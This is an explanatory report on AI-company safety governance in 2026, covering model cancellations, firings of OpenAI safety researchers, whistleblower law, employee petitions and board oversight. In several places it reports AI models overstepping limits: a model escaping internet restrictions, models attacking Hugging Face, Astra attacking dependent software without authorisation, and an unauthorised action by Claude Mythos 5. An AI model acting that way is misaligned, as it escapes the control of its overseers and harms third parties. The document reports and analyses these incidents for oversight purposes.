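Public pressure was unusually high. OpenAI had spent the summer explaining the Hugging Face attack and had just disclosed that another model had escaped its internet restrictions. Earlier in September, Altman had joined other industry leaders in calling for slower development. OpenAI's annual developer conference was to start the next day. Under such pressure, even a company with a powerless safety team might well have cancelled a flawed model.

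A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that OpenAI's safety staff are strong or weak. If they are strong, the company cancels a model like this one with a probability of 0.9. If they are weak and nobody outside is watching, the probability is only 0.2. On seeing a cancellation, the observer should then put the chance that the staff are strong at

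0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2) ≈ 82%

Heavy public pressure might raise the second probability to 0.7. The same cancellation then gives

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7) ≈ 56%

This is barely more than the 50% the observer started with. The figures are invented, but any figures will have this effect if pressure makes weak and strong safety teams achieve similar results.

OpenAI also had much less to lose by cancelling this model than by holding back GPT-6 Astra. It had released Astra at the start of the month and two other models in the same family only the week before, and it said that more would follow soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. Customers had something new to use in the meantime. OpenAI released Astra despite rating its hacking ability Critical. In simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models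 to attack, without authorisation, software that other programs depend on. This doesn't show that the release was wrong, because OpenAI had added safeguards. But anyone who treats the cancellation as evidence of a strong safety team should also consider the decision to release Astra.

A list of all the models that safety staff objected to, with management's decision on each, would be much better evidence because it would include the warnings that executives rejected, which rarely become public. Cancelling a model with no close substitute in a quiet month would also be stronger evidence than this cancellation.

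### Arrangements at other companies

Anthropic also paused some training in the summer of 2026. In mid-August it had maintained that its most capable models didn't need a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, around the start of September, the company disclosed that it had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 acted without authorisation. Two companies with different rules and different people in charge of safety took a similar step after similarly embarrassing incidents, so the incidents probably explain more of the decision to pause than the reporting lines do.

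Anthropic's alignment researchers work within research, but in 2025 the Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, belonged to the policy department. This made it more independent of the people who train the models. But the person with the most formal authority over safety, Jared Kaplan, was close to research. He was already chief science officer when Anthropic made him its Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024. Someone who holds both posts understands the models unusually well but also has a stake in their success.

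Google DeepMind gathered much of its technical safety work into one organisation in early 2024 and kept it inside the laboratory. A separate Responsibility and Safety Council reviews research and products, and in 2025 the chief operating officer co-chaired it. The council separates review from research to some extent, but not from management. Both companies may have changed these arrangements since.

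Earlier reorganisations mostly involved teams concerned with discrimination, misinformation and similar harms, so they are only a rough guide to disputes about catastrophic risk. Google's Ethical AI team was part of its research division, but that didn't protect Timnit Gebru, who co-led the team. She lost her job in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Google maintained that she had resigned. Two months later, it put its responsible-AI work under a new head, Marian Croak.

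In March 2023 Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team, which had worked directly with product designers, but kept a central Office of Responsible AI that wrote company rules. That November Meta did nearly the opposite, breaking up its central Responsible AI team and moving most of the staff to the group that built generative AI products. Neither working closely with product staff nor being separate from them has reliably protected a team from its own management.

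## What can employees do when they disagree with a safety decision?

An employee who thinks a safety decision is wrong can argue with managers, appeal to a committee, organise colleagues, consult outside experts, inform a regulator or resign. Arguing with managers carries little risk but leaves the decision with the people who made it. Most of the other options involve people those managers don't control, and can lead to the employee losing their job.

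| Option | What it can achieve | What it can cost the employee |
|---|---|---|
| Arguing with managers | A change of plan before anyone has announced it | Goodwill with the people who decide on promotions |
| Appealing to a committee | A review by people who may be able to overrule the manager | The manager's trust, and sometimes the job |
| Organising colleagues | Proof that many people share the concern | Little if executives join in, more if they are the target |
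| Consulting outside experts | Better evidence and an independent opinion | Dismissal for leaking |
| Informing a regulator | An investigation or a fine | A long wait, with legal protection for only some reports |
| Resigning | Publicity and more freedom to speak | Salary, shares not yet earned and any further say inside |

### Arguing and appealing inside the company

OpenAI tolerated a good deal of internal argument in 2026. That summer Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher there, campaigned against new designs that would hide more of a model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that many AI models write out before they act. Reading this reasoning is one of the best ways to catch a model planning something it shouldn't. Balesni posted an outsider's proposal in a Slack channel whose two dozen members included the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August he and others had written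 their own version, which he discussed with a board member and a senior executive, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation republished by the Hindustan Times.

His colleague Tomek Korbak wrote publicly that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. The blogger thezvi quotes both remarks in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

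Employees who appeal to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) can get only a recommendation for a different decision. The board can order one, but employees who write to directors bypass their managers. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a Superalignment researcher, says he lost his job in April 2024 for taking security concerns to the board. OpenAI said he had leaked information. He replied that he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. The Information, which reported his dismissal and that of his colleague Pavel Izmailov, could not establish what the two had leaked.

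### Organising colleagues: Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its models' attack on Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a petition called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They worried about AI that designs its own successors faster than people can understand or control them. They didn't ask any company to slow down yet (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

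A copy of the public list that akrolsmir (2026) posted under the petition's title on the first day has 1,134 signatories.

| Employer | Signatories | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% |
| Google | 191 | 17% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% |
| Others | 18 | 2% |

Google and Meta are far larger than Anthropic, so the difference in the proportion of staff who signed is even greater than the difference in these numbers. The total later reached about 1,386. Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety at OpenAI, guessed that this was 8–10% of all employees at the leading developers.

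The petition's signatories included many people who already hold safety authority. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, as did Jared Kaplan, who became the company's Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024. At OpenAI, Pachocki, research chief Mark Chen and head of safety Saachi Jain signed. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, both companies officially endorsed the petition. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language.

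Executives could sign the petition because it did not change their decision rights. Amodei, for example, kept all his powers over Anthropic's models. If the petition had asked each company to give its safety team a veto over releases, executives who signed would have been promising to give up some of their power immediately. The petition also says that competition makes it hard for any company to slow down alone, which gives executives a reason to carry on until governments act.

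The support could still be sincere. A binding international system would eventually take important decisions away from the same executives, and it would benefit a company that wants to slow down but fears its rivals. Signatories also disagreed about what they wanted, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* found in their comments on the petition's website.

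Staff have made more direct demands on other subjects. Earlier in 2026, hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI urged their leaders to refuse Pentagon demands concerning domestic mass surveillance and autonomous killing, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. An executive who agreed to that letter could have lost a contract. *Pacing the Frontier* was easier for executives to support, so signing it carried less risk for staff. Even so, 267 of its first 1,134 signatories stayed anonymous.

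### Talking to outsiders: the dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni on 1 October 2026. All three had worked on AI safety for years. Korbak studied how to keep models' reasoning readable and was the technical contact for METR, the research nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases. Balesni tested models for misbehaviour and had been a founding member of Apollo Research, a safety organisation.

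The METR investigation had already caused friction. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders away from OpenAI's intellectual property, while Korbak worried that METR would see too little. OpenAI settled on a limited inquiry. METR hired Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, to help analyse the records, and Korbak talked with him on OpenAI's Slack and the encrypted messaging app Signal. Greenblatt had also written the proposal that Balesni circulated. Balesni says that after OpenAI authorised him to speak with Greenblatt, he sent Greenblatt a version of his own that contained no company secrets.

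On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but made its thinking less visible. OpenAI began looking for the source, and its security team questioned several employees, including these three, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. A week later, OpenAI called all three to separate meetings at 2 p.m. and fired them.

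The three safety researchers OpenAI fired each report a different explanation. Korbak says OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR but didn't tell him which messages it meant. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says he heard that he talked too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply that he had leaked secrets. He called the firings "pretextual", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Wang says OpenAI accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email.

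Korbak, Wang and Balesni answered on 8 October in a letter to two of OpenAI's safety bodies and its Mission Advisory Council. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they denied being The Information's source and said the article had damaged their campaign. They wrote that OpenAI was still developing its policies on contact with METR while Korbak did the job, and that he had followed the policies in place at the time. They also said Balesni had checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

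Wang still had access to the executive's mailbox from earlier recruiting work. She had asked to have it removed, but the IT department never did so, and messages for both of them arrived in one inbox. She accidentally opened a sensitive message and told the executive within minutes.

OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and described "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". They denied that anyone had lost a job for raising safety concerns, and said OpenAI remained very forgiving of honest mistakes. *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* (Financial Express) quotes the statement at length. OpenAI also told Forlini (2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct, which it did not connect to METR (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over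 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). A spokeswoman later said that OpenAI hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this was only one reason for the firings, and that Wang's access to the mailbox was not in itself the problem.

The public still doesn't know which information OpenAI thinks the researchers mishandled, who received it, or which written policy forbade this. OpenAI hasn't described the further breach of trust or said whether it involved all three. Nobody has publicly identified The Information's source, and Greenblatt denies that it was him. Korbak and colleagues mention rumours about a shared board-level memo, which they say OpenAI never raised with them.

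OpenAI had a reasonable motive to investigate, because the design of a leading model is extremely valuable and self-deleting messages leave an investigator with nothing to check. The company may also have legal reasons for not publishing evidence about former staff. But if it had clear proof against each of the three people, it is hard to see why it would give them separate explanations and put none in writing. Korbak also makes a fair point that security-minded people commonly use disappearing messages, so using them is consistent with ordinary caution as well as with hiding a leak.

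If the same investigation found non-safety engineers sending self-deleting messages to outsiders, and OpenAI only warned them, the researchers' account would become much more likely. OpenAI hasn't published anything like this. Balesni later wrote that part of him hoped it had been "a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

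Signing the petition probably had little to do with it. Wang signed, but so did 393 other OpenAI employees, including the executives who ran research and safety.

### Why unclear rules favour management

Whatever the truth about the firings, the remaining staff have to guess how much contact with outsiders OpenAI will tolerate. Suppose a safety researcher thinks she has a 1 in 100 chance of losing her job if she calls an outside tester, and that losing it would cost her $2 million in pay and shares. On average, the call costs her $20,000, while most of the benefit goes to other people. She will skip some calls, including many the company would have approved. If a clear rule reduced the chance to 1 in 10,000, the average cost would fall to $200.

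A vague policy on contact with outsiders gives management control without forbidding anything. It also lets management choose whom to punish. If 50 employees message outsiders and the policy could cover all of them, investigators can find a violation by any employee they examine. This is a problem for honest managers too, because they can't easily show that they would have treated anyone else the same way.

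Safety staff are also an important source of information for outside assessors. An assessor with permission to read every record may still miss the important one unless an employee points it out. Wang said she feared that employees would be too scared to tell assessors "what's really going on", and Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were afraid. These are second-hand reports from people in a dispute with the company, though fear would be natural after such abrupt dismissals.

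Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI agreed with the letter's recommendations in general, and thezvi called good rules on this point a key early test of whether that agreement was sincere. Anthropic took a step in this direction in October 2026 by telling its staff to share information with METR except in certain categories, such as the design of its models. Employees can follow a rule like that, but it would not have settled Balesni's case. He most wanted to talk to outsiders about the effect of a model's design on how much of its reasoning people can read, and that design is one of the company's most valuable secrets.

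### Reporting to a regulator

The law protects employees more firmly when they report to a government than when they talk to an outside researcher or a journalist. Much of this protection is recent.

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo said he had given up his equity to stay free to criticise OpenAI, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares and that he hadn't known about the clause. Vox then published company documents that contained the clause and had his signature on them. OpenAI dropped the clause and released most former employees from it.

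California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the most powerful AI models from punishing certain employees for reporting a danger, or making them sign contracts that prevent such reports. It protects reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, the employee's superiors or a colleague with the power to investigate. The employee must reasonably believe that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage.

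Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the person who made the report every month and inform directors every quarter. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

These protections apply only to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents. Korbak and Balesni would probably qualify, but an engineer who trains models and notices something dangerous might not. SB 53 also doesn't list outside nonprofits or newspapers among the protected recipients. Balesni's warnings to senior colleagues might therefore be protected if they described a serious enough danger, but his messages to Greenblatt would not be. Other California law protects employees more broadly if they report a suspected violation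 of the law.

New York's RAISE Act, a similar law on the safety of powerful models, takes effect in January 2027. It has no whistleblower protections of its own because legislators removed that section from an earlier draft. Employees in New York have to rely on the state's general labour law, which protects current and former employees who report a suspected violation of the law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They normally have to try to notify their employer before going to the authorities.

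The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees, and no contract can waive its protections. The EU's AI Office runs a confidential channel for reports. The directive also protects someone who goes to the press if the authorities have failed to act or the public is in imminent danger. But it covers only breaches of particular EU laws, so it may not help an employee who thinks a lawful decision is reckless. A researcher employed in San Francisco would probably also struggle to use it to challenge a dismissal there.

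A change in federal law could weaken the American protections indirectly. Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* criticised Anthropic for quietly circulating a draft bill that would bar states from requiring safety plans, independent evaluations or incident reports. If a company no longer had these duties, its employees would have fewer violations to report. Anthropic has said it will rewrite the part of the bill that overrides state law.

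### Resigning in protest

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model. He wrote, "Neither company is acting responsibly," and accused both of racing toward AI that improves itself. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* reports that he urged other researchers to demand different conditions, and suggested agreements between rivals or a temporary ban on some advances.

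Coxon's complaint was mostly about the AI race rather than any particular decision at Anthropic. He said he had not seen the company compromise on safety to stay ahead, but feared that pressure would lead teams to skip steps. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* reports that he left after four months, two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares. This makes it harder to accuse him of seeking money, though he still owned shares in OpenAI.

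Coxon acknowledged that his departure alone would not slow anyone down, according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that his post nevertheless had more than 115 million views, and that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Amodei and Altman endorsed pacing soon afterwards, and on 12 September Altman promised outside assessors more access.

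The summer's incidents had already put both companies under pressure, so the resignation probably wasn't the only cause. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack had shaken Coxon, and METR could produce it only because OpenAI had let it see internal records. The report and the resignation may have strengthened each other's effect.

David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left around the start of October and explained his reasons in *The Atlantic*. He called his colleagues smart and hard-working but thought the company's culture was unsuited to the danger. OpenAI had succeeded by trial and error, and he argued that the inevitable failures were becoming more serious as models improved. Business Standard's *OpenAI safety employee quits, urges nuclear-level safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports his view that AI companies should operate more like nuclear power plants,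 with slow planning and several layers of protection. Mint adds that before anyone builds much more capable models, he wanted new science on how models behave when nobody is watching. OpenAI answered that it was working with more outside evaluators and improving its monitoring, and that it paused training or held models back when necessary.

A complaint about culture is harder for a company to investigate and refute than a complaint about one skipped test. Robinson wrote up the evidence for each major launch, which makes the essay's judgement more credible, but the essay is weaker as proof of any particular failure.

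### Doubts among those who stayed

Many employees with similar fears have kept their jobs. Sources for Axios' November 2026 report described debates at OpenAI and Anthropic over whether to stop releasing future frontier models to the public and use them only internally. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that several employees thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

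Reserving the strongest models for internal use would be only a partial victory for these employees, because it would protect the public from misuse by customers but not from the dangers of internal use. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and cited a recent delay to pretraining as evidence that the company would make sacrifices for security. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

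Anonymous sources keep their jobs, but nobody can question them about what they saw. Accounts from more than two dozen people also can't show how common a view is at companies with thousands of employees. After the report, Representative Greg Casar said the public deserved to hear from these employees directly, IBTimes UK reported. Testimony under their own names would be much more persuasive, but it would also put their careers at much greater risk.

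### Should safety-minded staff leave?

Yoshua Bengio (2026), whose research helped make modern AI possible, argued in an essay for Transformer that people who truly prioritise safety should leave the leading companies. He thinks their safety work isn't slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because it can conflict with the companies' main aim of making the next model easier to ship. He said he had once believed what he needed to believe to continue work he loved, and asked researchers to check whether they were doing the same. CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* reports that many Anthropic employees became very rich after the company sold shares to the public. Owning shares can cloud an employee's judgement, though someone who has sold them can better afford to quit.

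Bengio conceded that staff have real reasons to stay, above all their access to information and resources that outsiders lack. He has a stake in the question because he runs LawZero, a nonprofit that builds AI with a different design and wants to recruit such staff. His argument may still be right, but his alternative is open only to researchers whom LawZero or a similar organisation can employ.

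In his essay *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, made a case for staying at an AI company one disagrees with. He imagined a rushed developer where only about ten employees take the risk of losing control of its models seriously. They can't make the company stop, but they could run inexpensive monitoring, collect evidence that models misbehave and try out safeguards, as long as this didn't inconvenience their colleagues much.

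That condition is difficult to meet, because most useful safeguards make somebody's work harder. A monitor that stops an AI agent also delays the engineer waiting for its results. The ten people would need unusual political skill, and enough chips to do anything ambitious. Even 3% of a large developer's computing power would be a huge amount for ten people, but the Superalignment team was publicly promised 20% and still couldn't get what it asked for.

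The choice to stay or resign also depends on who would replace the employee. If a safety researcher's successor would do nearly the same work, her resignation does little harm to safety inside the company and may achieve something outside it. It does more harm if the company would leave the post empty or fill it with someone who never objects. Someone who improves models' general abilities has less reason to stay, because that work speeds up the race that people like Coxon fear.

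Staff may have most influence while the company believes they could leave. Wiblin argued that companies fear their employees will decide they work for the bad guys, which would make it harder to keep and hire talented people. Once an employee resigns, they can no longer threaten to leave. If ten people leave one at a time over two years, the company can replace each of them. It would have to take them more seriously if they jointly announced that they would leave unless it delayed a particular model. OpenAI's staff showed the influence of a joint threat in November 2023, when they threatened to leave to bring Altman back. But employees who make such a threat have to be willing to carry it out, and managers will know whom to exclude from the next discussion.

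### Who remains

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman warned that the people who care most about an organisation's quality are often the first to leave when it declines, which removes its strongest critics. OpenAI's history in 2024 fits this pattern. By May, Transformer had counted eight recent departures among staff known for their safety concerns, including the two researchers OpenAI had fired. Only three of the ten research and policy staff credited on a December 2023 Superalignment grants announcement were still at the company.

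Meanwhile, OpenAI grew from about 770 employees at the time of the November 2023 crisis to 1,700 a year later, according to Obsolete's *End of an Era*. Kokotajlo estimates that the number working on the safety of very advanced AI fell from about 30 to 16. If he is right, their share of the staff dropped from roughly 4% to 1%. Even if none of them had left, it would have fallen to under 2%. New employees also had less reason to care about promises that OpenAI had made before they arrived.

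But OpenAI did hire outspoken safety researchers again. Korbak and Balesni joined after most of the 2024 departures, and Wang, a former intern, returned in 2025. Within about a year they were campaigning for readable AI reasoning, outside investigators and a slower AI race. The next researcher with such views will know what happened to them, and may prefer to work for METR, LawZero or another developer. OpenAI could make the job more attractive by publishing clear rules on outside contact and following them even when an employee uses that contact to say something inconvenient.

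## How much power do boards and trusts have over management?

A board of directors can dismiss the chief executive, which formally makes it the most powerful body in a company. OpenAI's board used that power in November 2023 and had to reinstate the chief executive within five days. Since then, two state governments have insisted on a strong safety committee at OpenAI, and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has gained the right to elect most of that company's directors. Neither the committee nor the trust is publicly known to have stopped a model.

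### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI began as a non-profit, and in 2023 the non-profit's board still controlled the business that sold ChatGPT. Microsoft and the other investors had put in billions of dollars but had no votes and no seats on the board. Any four of the six directors could dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive, without warning anyone or asking permission.

- Friday 17 November: Ilya Sutskever, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo removed Altman from his job and from the board. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them, a phrase that Courthouse News quotes, but gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Greg Brockman lost his position as chairman and resigned.
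- The weekend: Investors and senior staff pressed the board to bring Altman back. He asked Murati by text whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, and she answered, "Sam this is very bad," according to Fortune (2026). That month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also turned down a proposal to merge the two companies, as Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025) recounts. On Sunday night the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch.
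- Monday 20 November: Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would run a new AI laboratory at Microsoft. OpenAI's staff signed a letter threatening to join them unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. It mentioned an assurance from Microsoft that there would be jobs for everyone.
- Tuesday 21 November: Late that night, the two sides agreed that Altman would return. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined D'Angelo on a new board, and the other three directors who had voted to fire Altman left.

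By most counts, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed the letter. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*, a summary of the later trial evidence, puts the number above 750.

Many of the signatories also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital had been preparing to buy shares from OpenAI's staff at a valuation of about $86 billion. A mass departure would have made those shares nearly worthless. The sale went ahead after Altman came back.

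### What people have since said under oath

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in spring 2026, and most of the people involved had to give their account under oath.

Sutskever, who began the process, testified that he had been thinking about his concerns for roughly a year before the vote, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Toner said he then approached her, and that the directors acted on a "pattern of behavior" involving honesty rather than any one event. Robertson and Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial live, also reported that Toner learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter and wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little.

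Toner testified that much of the documentation behind the decision came from Sutskever and Murati. Murati privately supported the decision but was at the same time in touch with Altman about his possible return. The directors had therefore relied on a witness who wouldn't defend the decision in public.

Altman called his removal an "incredible betrayal". According to Quartz (2026), he said the directors gave him little justification beyond claiming he had been less than forthcoming. He has an obvious interest in saying this, but the board's public statement was just as vague.

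The testimony also makes the staff letter look less like a vote of confidence in Altman. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, signed it because she feared that staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. According to SarkariForms, she believed Altman's return was the best way to keep OpenAI from falling apart. Sutskever signed too, three days after voting to fire Altman, and called it a last attempt to save the company from destruction.

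Microsoft had no vote on the new board but had some influence over who joined. Courthouse News reported that the jury saw texts in which Nadella and Altman discussed new directors.

### Why the board lost

One explanation is that staff and investors held the real power all along. The directors had the legal right to decide, but the people who could build the next model were able to leave together, and Microsoft was ready to hire them. If this is right, more skilful directors would also have lost.

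Another explanation is that the board prepared badly. It accused Altman of dishonesty without giving an example, had no permanent successor ready and appointed two interim chief executives in three days. In a deposition in October 2025, Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the directors' inexperience. The directors did have some excuse for saying so little, because a pattern of behaviour is harder to describe in a press release than a single lie, and detailed examples might have exposed the colleagues who supplied them.

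The two explanations are easier to compare with some invented numbers. Suppose a board believes that keeping a chief executive it distrusts will do 30 units of damage to the organisation's mission. Firing him will do none if the staff accept it, but 100 if they walk out. If p is the probability of a walkout, firing him makes sense only when

100p < 30

which means that p has to be below 30%. A board that puts p at 10% will fire him, expecting 10 units of damage instead of 30. If the staff then revolt and p turns out to be 90%, the same board will want to reverse its decision.

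Preparation can lower p. The directors could have published two or three examples, briefed Microsoft in advance and found a successor whom the researchers respected. But the share sale and Microsoft's job offers raised p however well the board explained itself. Employees also had more reason to sign the letter as others signed. An employee who agreed with the board could expect to be left behind at an empty company once most of her colleagues had signed.

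The board's poor preparation probably explains why the revolt was almost unanimous. The staff's ability to leave better explains why the board couldn't wait for the anger to pass. With good evidence and a respected successor, the directors might have kept a third or half of the staff, which could have been enough to survive, but they would still have been taking a large risk.

In theory, the directors could have responded to the threat by closing OpenAI. A charity's board doesn't have to preserve a business that harms the charity's purpose, and the staff letter accused the directors of telling executives that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. But closing OpenAI would have done little for safety if nearly all of its researchers had continued their work at Microsoft.

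The board may also have been wrong about Altman. OpenAI's summary of the law firm's investigation said that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that his conduct did not require his removal. If that is correct, the revolt reversed a mistake, but it still showed later directors how hard it would be to dismiss a popular chief executive even with good reason.

### Two later bodies

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can act directly on a model, while Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust works mainly by choosing directors.

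| | OpenAI's SSC | Anthropic's Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Four directors of the non-profit | Five trustees, with one seat empty in October 2026 |
| Who chooses them | The non-profit's board | The trustees |
| Power over models | Can require safeguards or halt a release | Must approve a few kinds of decision under the safety framework |
| Power over managers | None of its own | Elects most of the directors, who can dismiss the chief executive |
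| Information | The chair receives what the company's directors receive | Advance notice of certain major actions |

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

At first the SSC had little independence, because its members included Altman and several OpenAI staff. In September 2024 OpenAI reorganised it under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Altman left the committee. The members now include Paul Nakasone, a retired general who ran US Cyber Command.

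Altman's removal and return started OpenAI's effort to change its corporate structure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. The original plan would have ended the non-profit's control over the business. But the non-profit still controls the business, which became a public benefit corporation in October 2025. Directors of this type of company must weigh a stated public purpose as well as profit.

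The SSC stayed with the non-profit. It can require safeguards for a model, or halt its release, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk limits. The committee can therefore act when it judges a rule inadequate, without having to prove that management broke it.

OpenAI's memorandum of understanding with the California Attorney General (2025) also gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. This sounds stronger than the board's power under OpenAI's safety framework, where management decides and the board may review the decision. The details are in a separate contract between the non-profit and the company. OpenAI has to give that contract to the attorney general, but the memorandum doesn't require OpenAI to publish it.

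The power to halt a model covers its release. The memorandum doesn't specifically mention stopping a training run or ending OpenAI staff's access to a model. The approval right might cover both, since it extends to safety practices during development, but a manager who wanted to keep a run going could dispute that.

In The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*, Kolter said that the committee could "request delays" until the company had met certain conditions, and that the agreements with the states largely confirmed the authority the committee already had. A right to request a delay is weaker than a right to impose one, but he may have been speaking loosely or describing how the committee prefers to work.

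As chair, Kolter may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He receives whatever the company's directors regularly receive, plus anything else they get about safety and security. But this access won't help him if management hasn't told the directors about a problem. The 2023 directors had a right to know about ChatGPT but learned of it too late.

### What the attorneys general required

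The attorneys general of Delaware and California became involved because they supervise charities, and OpenAI is a Delaware non-profit headquartered in California. Its purpose is to benefit all of humanity. Because humanity as a whole can't easily sue, Delaware law makes the attorney general its representative.

Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, reviewed the restructuring for more than a year and hired her own lawyers and financial advisers. As Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes, OpenAI dropped its plan to end the non-profit's control after she and her Californian colleague, Rob Bonta, had pressed it to do so. This is Jennings's own account, but the change in OpenAI's plan is a matter of public record. OpenAI also agreed to several conditions:

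- The non-profit's board alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- In matters of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and not the stockholders' financial interests.
- The chair of the SSC may not sit on the company's board.
- Within a year, at least one other director must also serve only on the non-profit's board.
- The company has to lend the non-profit the staff, models and other resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the non-profit's board decides.
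- California must receive 21 days' notice before the non-profit agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a material reduction in its own rights.

The weakest point is the overlap between the two boards. In May 2026 the non-profit had eight directors, including Altman, and all but Kolter also sat on the company's board. OpenAI had until late October to find a second director who would serve only the non-profit. If the non-profit asked for 20 engineers and the company refused, seven of the eight people settling the dispute would also be company directors.

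The mission-only rule is meant to address this conflict of interest, but it would be hard to enforce. A director who wants to release a model for its revenue can always argue that the model is safe enough, and a court would have to infer the real motive from emails or minutes. California also requires yearly training for directors who serve on both boards, to remind them that their duties are to the mission. The company's own compliance officer provides this training with outside lawyers.

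Critics disagreed about how much the states had achieved. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the non-profit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The non-profit's board did try to do so in November 2023, which complicates this claim. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who had helped organise opposition to the restructuring, was somewhat more positive. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* relays his view that the SSC's powers and the mission-only rule were "silver linings".

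Both attorneys general can go to court if OpenAI breaks the conditions. But they will usually learn about a breach from OpenAI, through notices and regular meetings. California may hire outside experts at the non-profit's expense, but only to review the major transactions that require 21 days' notice. Neither agreement provides for experts to examine a model before its release.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

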